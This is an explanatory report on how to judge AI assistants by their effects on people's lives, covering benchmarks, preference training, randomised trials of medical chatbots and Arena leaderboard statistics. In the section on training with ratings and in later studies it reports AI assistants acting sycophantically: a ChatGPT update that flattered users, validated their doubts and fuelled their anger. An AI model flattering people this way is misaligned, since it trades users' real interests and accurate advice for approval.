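# Which AI systems are better for people: judging AI by its effects on human lives

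## What the word "better" leaves open

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them to write code and summarise meetings, and also to ask whether to take a job or how to talk to a friend. Companies release new versions every few months and usually present each as better than the last. Their evidence is mostly test scores, sometimes with figures on how much users liked the new version. Whether those users end up better off is a separate question that has been studied less.

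In this report, an *AI system* is a model (the trained program that produces the text) together with the product, instructions and settings through which people use it, so the same model in two apps counts as two systems. An *assistant* is an AI system that people talk to for help, information or company. *Output quality* is how good a system's answers are, regardless of what anyone does with them. An *outcome* is how people are doing after using the system, in areas such as health, skills, mood and friendships. An *effect* is the difference between that outcome and the one the same people would have had under a stated alternative, called the *comparison condition*.

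### What a test score covers

The standard tests of AI models are called benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the right one. Models are ranked by their scores on the metric, often on a public leaderboard. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that journalists use leaderboards to report on the state of AI.

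A score is only as informative as the test's construct validity, which is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that their construct validity was often weak or undefended. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, so it misses the more realistic tests of the past two years.

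Better tests of a model's abilities would still not show how it affects people's lives. Even a perfect test of mathematical reasoning, for example, would not show whether a model helps a pupil who uses it for homework. That also depends on what she asks it, whether she reads the explanation or copies the answer, and what she would have done without it, none of which the test measures. *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* gives an example from Reiter's own work on AI for patients, where models repeatedly produced emotionally upsetting texts. The popular benchmarks of the time did not test for this, because they covered what was easy to measure.

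*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) has useful terms for this distinction. First-order effects concern the immediate output, such as whether an answer is accurate, toxic or biased. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using the system, such as changes in how they behave or work. Third-order effects are broad changes in society. A benchmark can answer a first-order question like "How often does the system give the most accurate answer?", but answering "Do AI assistants improve the quality of work?" requires studying people at work. In the vocabulary above, first-order effects are matters of output quality, and only the later orders are effects on people.

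Organisations that buy these systems often skip the second kind of question. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product with a clause forbidding it to "test or review" the product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute.

### Training on ratings

People's judgements help shape an AI assistant, but whether this makes the assistant good for people depends partly on what they judge.

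*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method it is named after in three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

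In the most common form of reward model, if two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training an AI system to score higher therefore trains it to give answers that people are predicted to pick when they read them.

Preference training mostly shapes the style of answers, which Lambert illustrates with a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells him to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one says the stress is normal and suggests a single practice run and then rest. A rater can say which reply she prefers, but she never finds out how the presentation went. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Preference training is now one of three main methods that developers apply after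 a model's initial training. The other two, imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, don't measure what happens to the user afterwards either.

The proxy can fail in a released product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained an update of ChatGPT. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began to withdraw it three days later after finding that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. This fault is called sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or conduct when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it.

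### A claim with five blanks

"A is better than B for people" sounds like a complete statement, but it has five blanks in it:

- by what standard of good
- compared with what
- over what period
- for whom
- by what measure

Suppose two AI assistants advise people who have quarrelled with a friend. A woman writes that her friend cancelled on her birthday dinner by text an hour beforehand, and that they then said some harsh things to each other. Assistant A tells her that she has every right to be hurt and that her friend owes her an apology. Assistant B asks whether the friend gave a reason and what she herself said in reply.

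Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of sampled conversations, and that 12% of those, or around 4,500, were about relationships.

Now suppose that researchers followed many users of A and B, and that both columns of this table came out as true.

| Blank | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of good | Feeling comforted | Keeping one's friendships |
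| Compared with | The other assistant | The other assistant |
| Period | The same evening | Three months |
| For whom | The user | The user and the friend |
| Measure | User's rating of how she feels, 1 to 7 | Both people's ratings of the friendship, 1 to 7 |

The example is invented, but the reversal is plausible. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got flattering advice became less willing to repair a conflict but rated the advice more highly.

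Leaving just one blank empty can make two people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose Ruth and Omar are comparing A with B, and they agree to judge them by how users feel on a scale from 1 to 7, but forget to specify the period. Ruth has figures from the same evening, when A's users average 5.5 and B's average 4.8. Omar has figures from three months later, when more of B's users have made up with their friends, and the averages are 4.9 for A and 5.2 for B. Ruth says that A makes people happier, and Omar says that B does. Both have good data, and their claims are compatible because they refer to different times.

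The other blanks cause similar confusion. "For whom" matters because the assistant has only the user's account. B's polite questions may lead her back to more mistreatment if her friend really is a bully, but A's sympathy may lead her to lose the friendship if she was the one who behaved badly. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which tries to score AI for its impact on people, makes the general point that context decides whether a behaviour helps or harms. The measure matters too, because her own rating of the friendship may reflect what she wishes were true, and a count of text messages would miss a reconciliation in person.

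Saying that A is better than B leaves open whether either is better than what the woman would have done without them. She might have called her sister or slept on it, and A can be better for her than B even if both are worse than a night's sleep.

Even a careful definition of "better" can leave the baseline open. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes replacing benchmark scores with "utility", defined as a person's capability after using an AI system minus her capability before. But "before" can mean either her level before she ever used the system or her unassisted level at the time of measurement. A programmer might score 65 on her own in January, then 90 with an assistant and 60 without it in July. Compared with her unassisted July score, the assistant adds 30 points. Compared with January, her own skill has dropped by 5 points. The paper gives a reason for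 each baseline (the July one captures help in the moment, the January one lasting change), but a reader who sees only "utility" cannot tell which was used. Neither figure shows the assistant's effect on her skill, because that requires knowing what she would have scored in July after six months of working without it.

Medicine has long dealt with a similar problem. Medical researchers learn to specify a question's population, intervention, comparator, outcome and time frame (PICOT), but they don't always do so. In *A look at the potential association between PICOT framing of a research question*, Borg Debono, Zhang and colleagues (2013) checked 23 trials of pain relief after knee replacement and found all five parts in only two. The trials with fuller questions were not clearly better reported, though 23 trials is a small sample.

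PICOT has no separate element for the standard of what counts as better. A trial of pain after surgery hardly needs one, because people agree that less pain is better. But they disagree about whether it is better to feel supported or to be corrected, so researchers comparing assistants have to state the standard separately from the measure.

### Finding out with a trial

Even with all five blanks filled, an effect is hard to measure because it is the difference between two outcomes for the same people, and nobody can go through the same quarrel twice, once with each system. Chat logs do not solve this. Anthropic says it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Comparing people who chose A with people who chose B does not solve it either. The angriest users may prefer A, which would make A look bad for friendships that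 were already in trouble.

A randomised trial avoids the problem by letting chance decide who uses what. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything, including things nobody thought to measure, such as how bad the quarrel was. A later difference between the groups then comes either from the assistants or from the luck of the draw, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. The group that gets the comparison condition is called the control group, and what it gets matters a good deal, even when it is meant to have no effect. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to reporting medical trials, cites an analysis of osteoarthritis trials in which dummy pills, injections and creams had different effects, so the same drug could look stronger or weaker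 depending on which dummy it was compared with.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a real trial close to the A and B example. The trial randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. The AI supported the user's views in one group, stayed neutral in another, and challenged the user in the third. All three versions ran on the same underlying model, and participants did not know which style they had. The fourth group used no AI and filled in surveys only at the start and the end, so for anything measured in between, the trial can compare the supportive AI with the neutral one but not with having no AI.

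The team also preregistered the study by publicly recording its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Otherwise, a team could try many measures and report whichever one showed a difference. By the usual convention, researchers accept a result as real if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If A and B do not differ and a team tries 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one passes this test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Since 2004, the leading medical journals' committee has had a policy of considering only trials registered before the first participant enrolled.

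Registration works only if the outcome is specific enough to hold the researchers to it. Hopewell and colleagues want researchers to state the general topic (such as "depression"), the instrument, the figure taken from each person, how those figures are combined across a group, and the time point. A study of friendship would therefore need to register something like "mean rating of the friendship, on a scale from 1 to 7, three months after the conversation" rather than just "friendship".

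Trials of different things use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size, *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals spread around their average:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose that after three months B's users rate their friendships at 5.1 on average and A's at 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means a randomly chosen user of B has about a 56% chance of rating their friendships higher than a randomly chosen user of A, where 50% would mean no difference.

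Detecting a small effect takes a large trial. With 100 people in each group, the plausible range for that 0.3-point difference (the 95% confidence interval) runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so A might be better. With 700 in each group, it runs from about 0.14 to 0.46.

The value of *d* also depends on which spread the difference is divided by. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the supportive AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral AI, and report this as *d* = 0.20. The gap of 0.19 points is smaller than in the invented case, but so is the implied spread, at a little under one point. For outcomes they measured repeatedly, they averaged each person's ratings over time and divided by the spread of those averages. Averaging evens out good and bad weeks, so this tends to give a larger *d* than a single survey would.

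*d* describes averages. A gain of 0.3 points could mean that every user's friendship improved slightly, or that one user in ten gained three points, perhaps by saving a friendship that would otherwise have ended, and the other nine gained nothing.

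## Better answers and better results for the user

An answer helps someone only if several other things go right too. An assistant that gives better answers can still be worse for its users overall if its disadvantages in other areas outweigh that improvement.

### From answer to outcome

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) presents a test case about a patient who tells an assistant that her leg is sore and that she may have pulled it. But one calf is swollen after a long journey, and she uses hormonal contraception, so she may have a blood clot. She plans to massage the leg and go to work.

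The assistant can help her only if she supplies these facts and it answers that she needs to be checked for a clot today. She then has to understand the answer, believe it and act on it. Finally, a clinic has to see her and find the clot if there is one.

A user can lose the benefit if any of these six steps fails. If researchers measure each step's success rate only among people for whom the earlier steps succeeded, they can multiply the rates to get the share of users who benefit.

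The table compares two invented assistants, System 1, which answers straight away, and System 2, which asks questions first. One row covers understanding, believing and acting to keep the sums short. The example assumes that the right action always works and that nobody benefits from an answer given without the necessary facts.

| Step | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the facts from the user | 60% | 85% |
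| Answers correctly, given the facts | 95% | 85% |
| User acts on the correct answer | 70% | 75% |
| User benefits (the three multiplied) | 40% | 54% |

A typical benchmark would rank System 1 ten points ahead because its questions include all the facts, but System 2 helps 14 more people in every hundred. Flawless answers would raise the share of people System 1 helps only from 40% to 42%, while getting the facts from 85% of its users would raise it to 57%.

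The table leaves out harm. System 2 gives wrong answers to about 13% of its users despite having the facts (0.85 × 0.15), compared with 3% for System 1. But System 1 answers 40% of its users without the facts, compared with 15% for System 2, so the total harm depends on what each system tells those users. Telling them "I can't tell from this, so see a doctor" does much less damage than telling them "try massaging it".

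### A trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured parts of this chain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They preregistered a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults, most of whom worked through two of ten written medical scenarios as though they were the patient. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

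Researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that the models' users had. If a third of those users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

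| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care when given the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The drop between the first two columns comes from the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those users added symptoms later. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

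More was lost when users gave their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of users' final answers included one. Users' lists were shorter than the models' but only slightly more accurate. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, while users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right.

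The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ was the weakest at naming conditions when given the full scenario but the best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error are too wide to establish these reversals, but the results don't support choosing an assistant by its score on the scenarios alone.

The fall from 95% to 34% in identifying the cause probably overstates what patients would lose. Whether someone with a dangerous headache goes to hospital matters more than whether they can name the cause, and accuracy in choosing the right level of care fell only from 56% to about 43%. The participants were also not ill and worked from a page of text. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too distressed to describe it at all. The trial recorded only what people said they would do, so it cannot show whether they would have done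 it.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions while their users scored below 20% on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on a scenario were unrelated to those of real users.

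### What newer models have changed

The participants in this trial used the assistants between August and October 2024. The models had come out that spring and are very old by today's standards. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether the people using them would do better too. Later studies have mostly looked at individual steps between a better model and better results for its users.

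AI models still seem weak at collecting facts from patients before giving advice. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested four written cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, the same models did this in none of the 12.

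The instruction did not always lead models to ask the right questions. In one case, a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning but is a diabetic who has skipped insulin, which can be life-threatening. Only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication when given the instruction, and none did without it. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients, and each case ran once per model and test condition.

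In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google had 130 people with their own health questions use both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the version that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to them, though developers might worry that the extra questions would be annoying. The team had told them not to act on what they read, so the result supports the first link of System 2's chain but not the last ones.

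Newer products can also give wrong answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to advise people on how urgently to seek care, among other things. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the service without users. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, advising a medical assessment within a day or two when the patient needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, it tended to give less urgent advice if family or friends had played down the symptoms.

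A correct reply can still be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy". The assistant should ask a question next, but in the example it puts the question at the end of a long answer, where a dizzy person may never reach it.

People may reject good advice or accept bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. The researchers did not warn them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The doctors became more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when they should not have. If users trusted System 2 in the example above more, more than 54% would benefit, but more would also follow its wrong answers.

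Teaching people how to use a chatbot can help them even if the model stays the same. In a Chinese trial with 2,113 people, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave everyone the same medical chatbot but first showed half of them short lessons on things like how to start a consultation. Raters judged from the transcripts how well people understood their own health needs. Those shown the lessons averaged 2.95, compared with 2.34 for the rest (*d* ≈ 0.54). They also had longer conversations, which may have given the raters more evidence of understanding. The trial had no group without the chatbot and did not measure anyone's health.

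Sometimes a model's help does improve its users' answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without it did. Medical students presumably know which symptoms to mention and can tell a plausible diagnosis from a poor one, which Bean's participants often could not. The same model can therefore help one group a lot without helping another.

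### Patients' health in Kenya

Few of these studies come close to measuring whether anyone got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that did, although the AI's users were clinicians. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool ran on GPT-4o, read the officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

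Two findings gave good reason to expect healthier patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) had covered 39,849 visits in the same network of clinics and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the new trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were also more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult.

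The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Better diagnoses and plans had not clearly improved patients' health.

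The "acts" link may explain part of this. Experts reviewed 1,000 visits with a red alert and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so better care could have improved this measure only slightly. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a useful one is quite possible. Preventing even five of the usual 20 or so failures per 1,000 patients would be worthwhile, especially as the tool cost four cents per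 patient.

A null result like this can occur even when the model's advice is good, because the tool may deliver it unhelpfully, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. How users respond can also change with practice, as they learn when to trust the advice or grow tired of alerts. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of such tools and found that only 51 took account of changes like these.

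Assistants that deal directly with patients are beginning to reach clinics too. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested one in a primary care clinic, but a feasibility study comes before a trial of whether patients do better.

### Changing only the model

The medical trials mostly compare having an assistant with not having one. To test whether a *better* model gives better results, researchers have to randomly assign people to models of different strength inside the same product. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) did this with residents of New York and New Jersey, who searched several thousand real concerts, plays and sports events for the one they would most like to attend. Some used menus and a search box, some used a chat assistant, and some used both.

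Each person then made a series of choices between a ticket to their event and cash amounts from $0 to $50. One in 20 participants received what they had picked in one of these choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The 156 people in the chat group were randomly assigned GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, or one of two much newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The newer models made no significant difference to how much people valued their event, how satisfied they were or how long they searched. The estimated value was about $5 lower with each of the newer models, with 95% confidence intervals running from roughly $16 lower to between $5 and $6 higher. The average value in the chat group was about $25. With a sample this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about $15 or more. The result therefore rules out a very large advantage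 for the newer models, but not a moderate advantage or a substantial disadvantage.

By comparison, people who had both menus and chat valued their events $7.72 more than people with chat alone, a significant difference. Allu and Kagan conclude that platforms should invest in search page design rather than in stronger models. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because a difference between models as large as the one between interfaces could easily have gone undetected.

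The design also gave the stronger models little chance to be useful. All three models worked from events found by the same search system, and their instructions limited replies to one or two sentences. Allu and Kagan say that only the wording of the replies varied, but the instructions they reproduce also let the model choose which of the events to display. A stronger model that could ask about someone's tastes and run its own searches might have done better.

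The experiment is more informative about the first link. Without a menu, people had to guess what was on offer, and a more eloquent reply does not help someone who guesses wrong. Chat users searched an average of 1.10 of the three event categories, compared with 1.87 for people with menus, and made about twice as many requests for things not in the catalogue. One asked for food events, when there were only music, sports, and arts and theatre. The loss was mostly among people with no particular event in mind, who valued their choice about $16 less with chat than with menus.

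### When output quality is enough

Tests of output quality are still useful. They take less work than trials, since a developer can put the same thousand questions to every new model overnight, while the Kenyan trial needed 9,691 patients and took almost three months to enrol them. They also make models easier to compare, because everyone can run the same test, whereas two trials usually differ in their participants, products and tasks. And they are quick, so they are often the only evidence available for a newly released model. Bean's results appeared about 16 months after the last conversation, by which time newer models were available.

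Good output is often necessary for good results. If an assistant is right only 30% of the time when it has the facts, at most 30% of its users can benefit from correct advice, however well it gathers those facts and explains its answers. A low accuracy score can therefore be a good reason to reject a system, even though a high score is not enough to choose one. If two systems are otherwise alike, the one with more accurate answers will help more people. But it is hard to know that they are alike, because a new model may also ask different questions, write longer replies or sound more confident.

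Good output can be enough when it is itself the result the person wanted. An assistant that explains how to fill in a tax return depends on the user to supply the right figures, follow the explanation and file on time. A system that has the records and files a correct return has done the job, even if the user doesn't understand the return.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests work of this kind. It gives real paid freelance projects to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable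 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

For a client with similar projects, this result is close to a direct measure of which system is better, because the brief already contains the facts and the client doesn't have to interpret advice to get the finished work. The gap between 41% and 21% means that about 20 more projects in every hundred meet a professional standard. That gap would matter much less to a student who needed to learn how to do the work but handed in the system's work as her own.

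The client's results still depend partly on the client's own judgment. At 41.3%, the AI's work still falls short of the professional's on more than half of the projects. The evaluators could compare the two versions, but a client who hires the AI instead of the professional has to notice bad work without that comparison.

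## What users choose and how it leaves them

A trial of outcomes can take months, and developers or researchers first have to decide which outcomes are good for other people. It would be much easier to let people try two systems and call the one they choose better.

The argument for making preference the standard has three premises:

1. People know better than anyone else what is good for them.
2. Their choices between AI systems express this knowledge.
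3. They choose with the consequences in view.

If all three are true, the system a person chooses is the one most likely to leave her better off. But if she doesn't know the consequences when she chooses, her choice shows only what appealed to her at the time.

### Who knows what is good for a user

A woman who asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city knows how bored she is at work and how much she would miss her mother, but the company that built the assistant doesn't. It also doesn't know what kind of answers she likes, and people differ a lot in this. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated the tastes of people who had compared answers from 105 AI models. The average user slightly preferred an answer with a table to the same answer without one, but 42% of users preferred it without, and 46% disliked emoji.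 When the researchers simulated users who each had to stick to one of ten models, the best model for the average user was not the best one for 53% of them.

But people also have false beliefs about what will help them. The patient with a swollen calf in the earlier example thinks she has pulled a muscle, so she may well prefer an assistant that suggests a massage to one that sends her to a clinic because she might have a blood clot.

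A defender of preference can reply that she still knows best what she wants, which is to stay healthy and keep her job, and is only wrong about how to get it. But this reply supports only a narrower premise, that her choice is good evidence about her aims and tastes. Her choice is poor evidence about facts she doesn't know, which are often the reason she asked.

### From votes to a ranking

The best-known ranking of AI models by preference comes from Arena, a public website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced under its earlier name. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can vote for either answer, declare a tie or say both are bad. The site names the models only after she votes, so their reputations can't influence her.

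Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A computer then finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change nothing. Reward models in preference training use the same formula on a different scale, where a one-point lead equals a lead of about 174 points on Arena.

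| Gap in score | Share of votes for the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 174 | 73% |
| 400 | 91% |

The gap implied by a win rate is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. A 57% win rate gives 400 × log₁₀(0.57/0.43), or about 49 points.

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are now about this small. For 16–22 November, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on Arena, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 1527 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 29th with 1482. By the formula, voters would pick the leader over the 29th model only about 56% of the time.

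A 57% win rate for system A over system B can arise in two different ways. Everyone might slightly prefer A overall but choose whichever answer happened to be better each time. Or 57% of people might always prefer A and the other 43% always prefer B, in which case giving everyone A would disappoint nearly half of them.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found signs of real disagreement among users in about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models. People's votes agreed much better within a language than across languages. Grok 4, for example, was among the top five models overall but came last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some language groups cast few votes, so individual placings like this one may be partly noise. The paper also found that most votes for one model over another were cancelled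 out by a vote the other way, but this proves little on its own, since if one model wins 57 of 100 votes, 86 of them cancel out.

The method also needs a fair sample of comparisons, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. That study found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best performer, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and luck typically moves each score by 10 points. The top one will look about 15 points better than it is, a third of the gap between first and 29th place in November.

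Even a fair ranking would not show whether any of the models is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked at 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. In 14 pairs of models that came up often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when voters cast most of these votes. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI improved. They controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts but did not have the text, so a shift towards harder questions could explain some of the rise.

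Across the whole site, users would have preferred a typical model from August 2024 to one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet they were no less likely to reject both answers, as "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### What a vote expresses

A vote on Arena is supposed to show which answer serves the voter better. Fradkin and colleagues used about 115,000 comparisons in English from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much factual accuracy, length, formatting and other features of an answer affected people's votes. They had an AI model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10.

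Accuracy mattered most, but less than one might hope. A user with average tastes would pick an answer scoring 10 for accuracy over an otherwise similar answer scoring 7 only 57% of the time. Between a 7 and a 3, the same user would pick the more accurate answer 73% of the time. When two answers were equally accurate, one that was a standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, so that much extra length influenced the choice slightly more than the difference between a 7 and a 10. On the judge's scale, a 7 can mean a minor error or an unsupported claim, which some people might reasonably overlook, but a 3 is a much worse answer and still beat a 7 about a quarter of the time.

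Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy, as rated by an AI judge. This figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without that assumption, the data are equally consistent with 10% of users mildly preferring inaccuracy. The model also treats each vote as if it came from a different person, so some of the 16% may be people who ignored accuracy once, perhaps because they wanted a joke or a poem. The AI judge also makes mistakes. When the researchers sorted answers into low, middle and high accuracy, a second AI judge agreed with the first on about 81% of them.

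The votes can't show whether people didn't notice an error or didn't care about it. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge usually doesn't know, so if one answer says three days and the other says ten, she may well vote for the one with the better layout, even though she cares about food poisoning. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly criticises such rankings for favouring answers that seem helpful and only weakly rewarding correctness, honesty and safety.

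Over a million votes, random mistakes even out, because some voters miss an error in answer A and others miss one in answer B. But a shared preference for long answers pushes most votes the same way, and collecting more votes doesn't correct it. Arena therefore adjusts its scores for style, which can remove the advantage of length. If no voter notices an error in one answer, however, this adjustment can't give the correct answer credit for avoiding it.

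The problem becomes more serious when a company uses votes to personalise its product. Fradkin and colleagues turned simulated users' tastes into instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as a request for concise answers or for tables. They predicted that users would prefer the personalised answer 68% of the time. Nearly all of the predicted gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, while changes in accuracy contributed little. Links made up 42% of the gain, but the calculation values a link equally whether or not it works. Giving tables to a reader who likes them does serve her better, but broken links don't help someone who wants to check the facts.

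### Using something more than one wants to

Companies can also infer what people want from engagement, meaning how much and how often they use a product. Engagement is easy to record and doesn't require a survey. Companies that do this assume that people who stay longer are getting more out of the product.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this with the example of a guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps at a party. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may hope the host takes it away.

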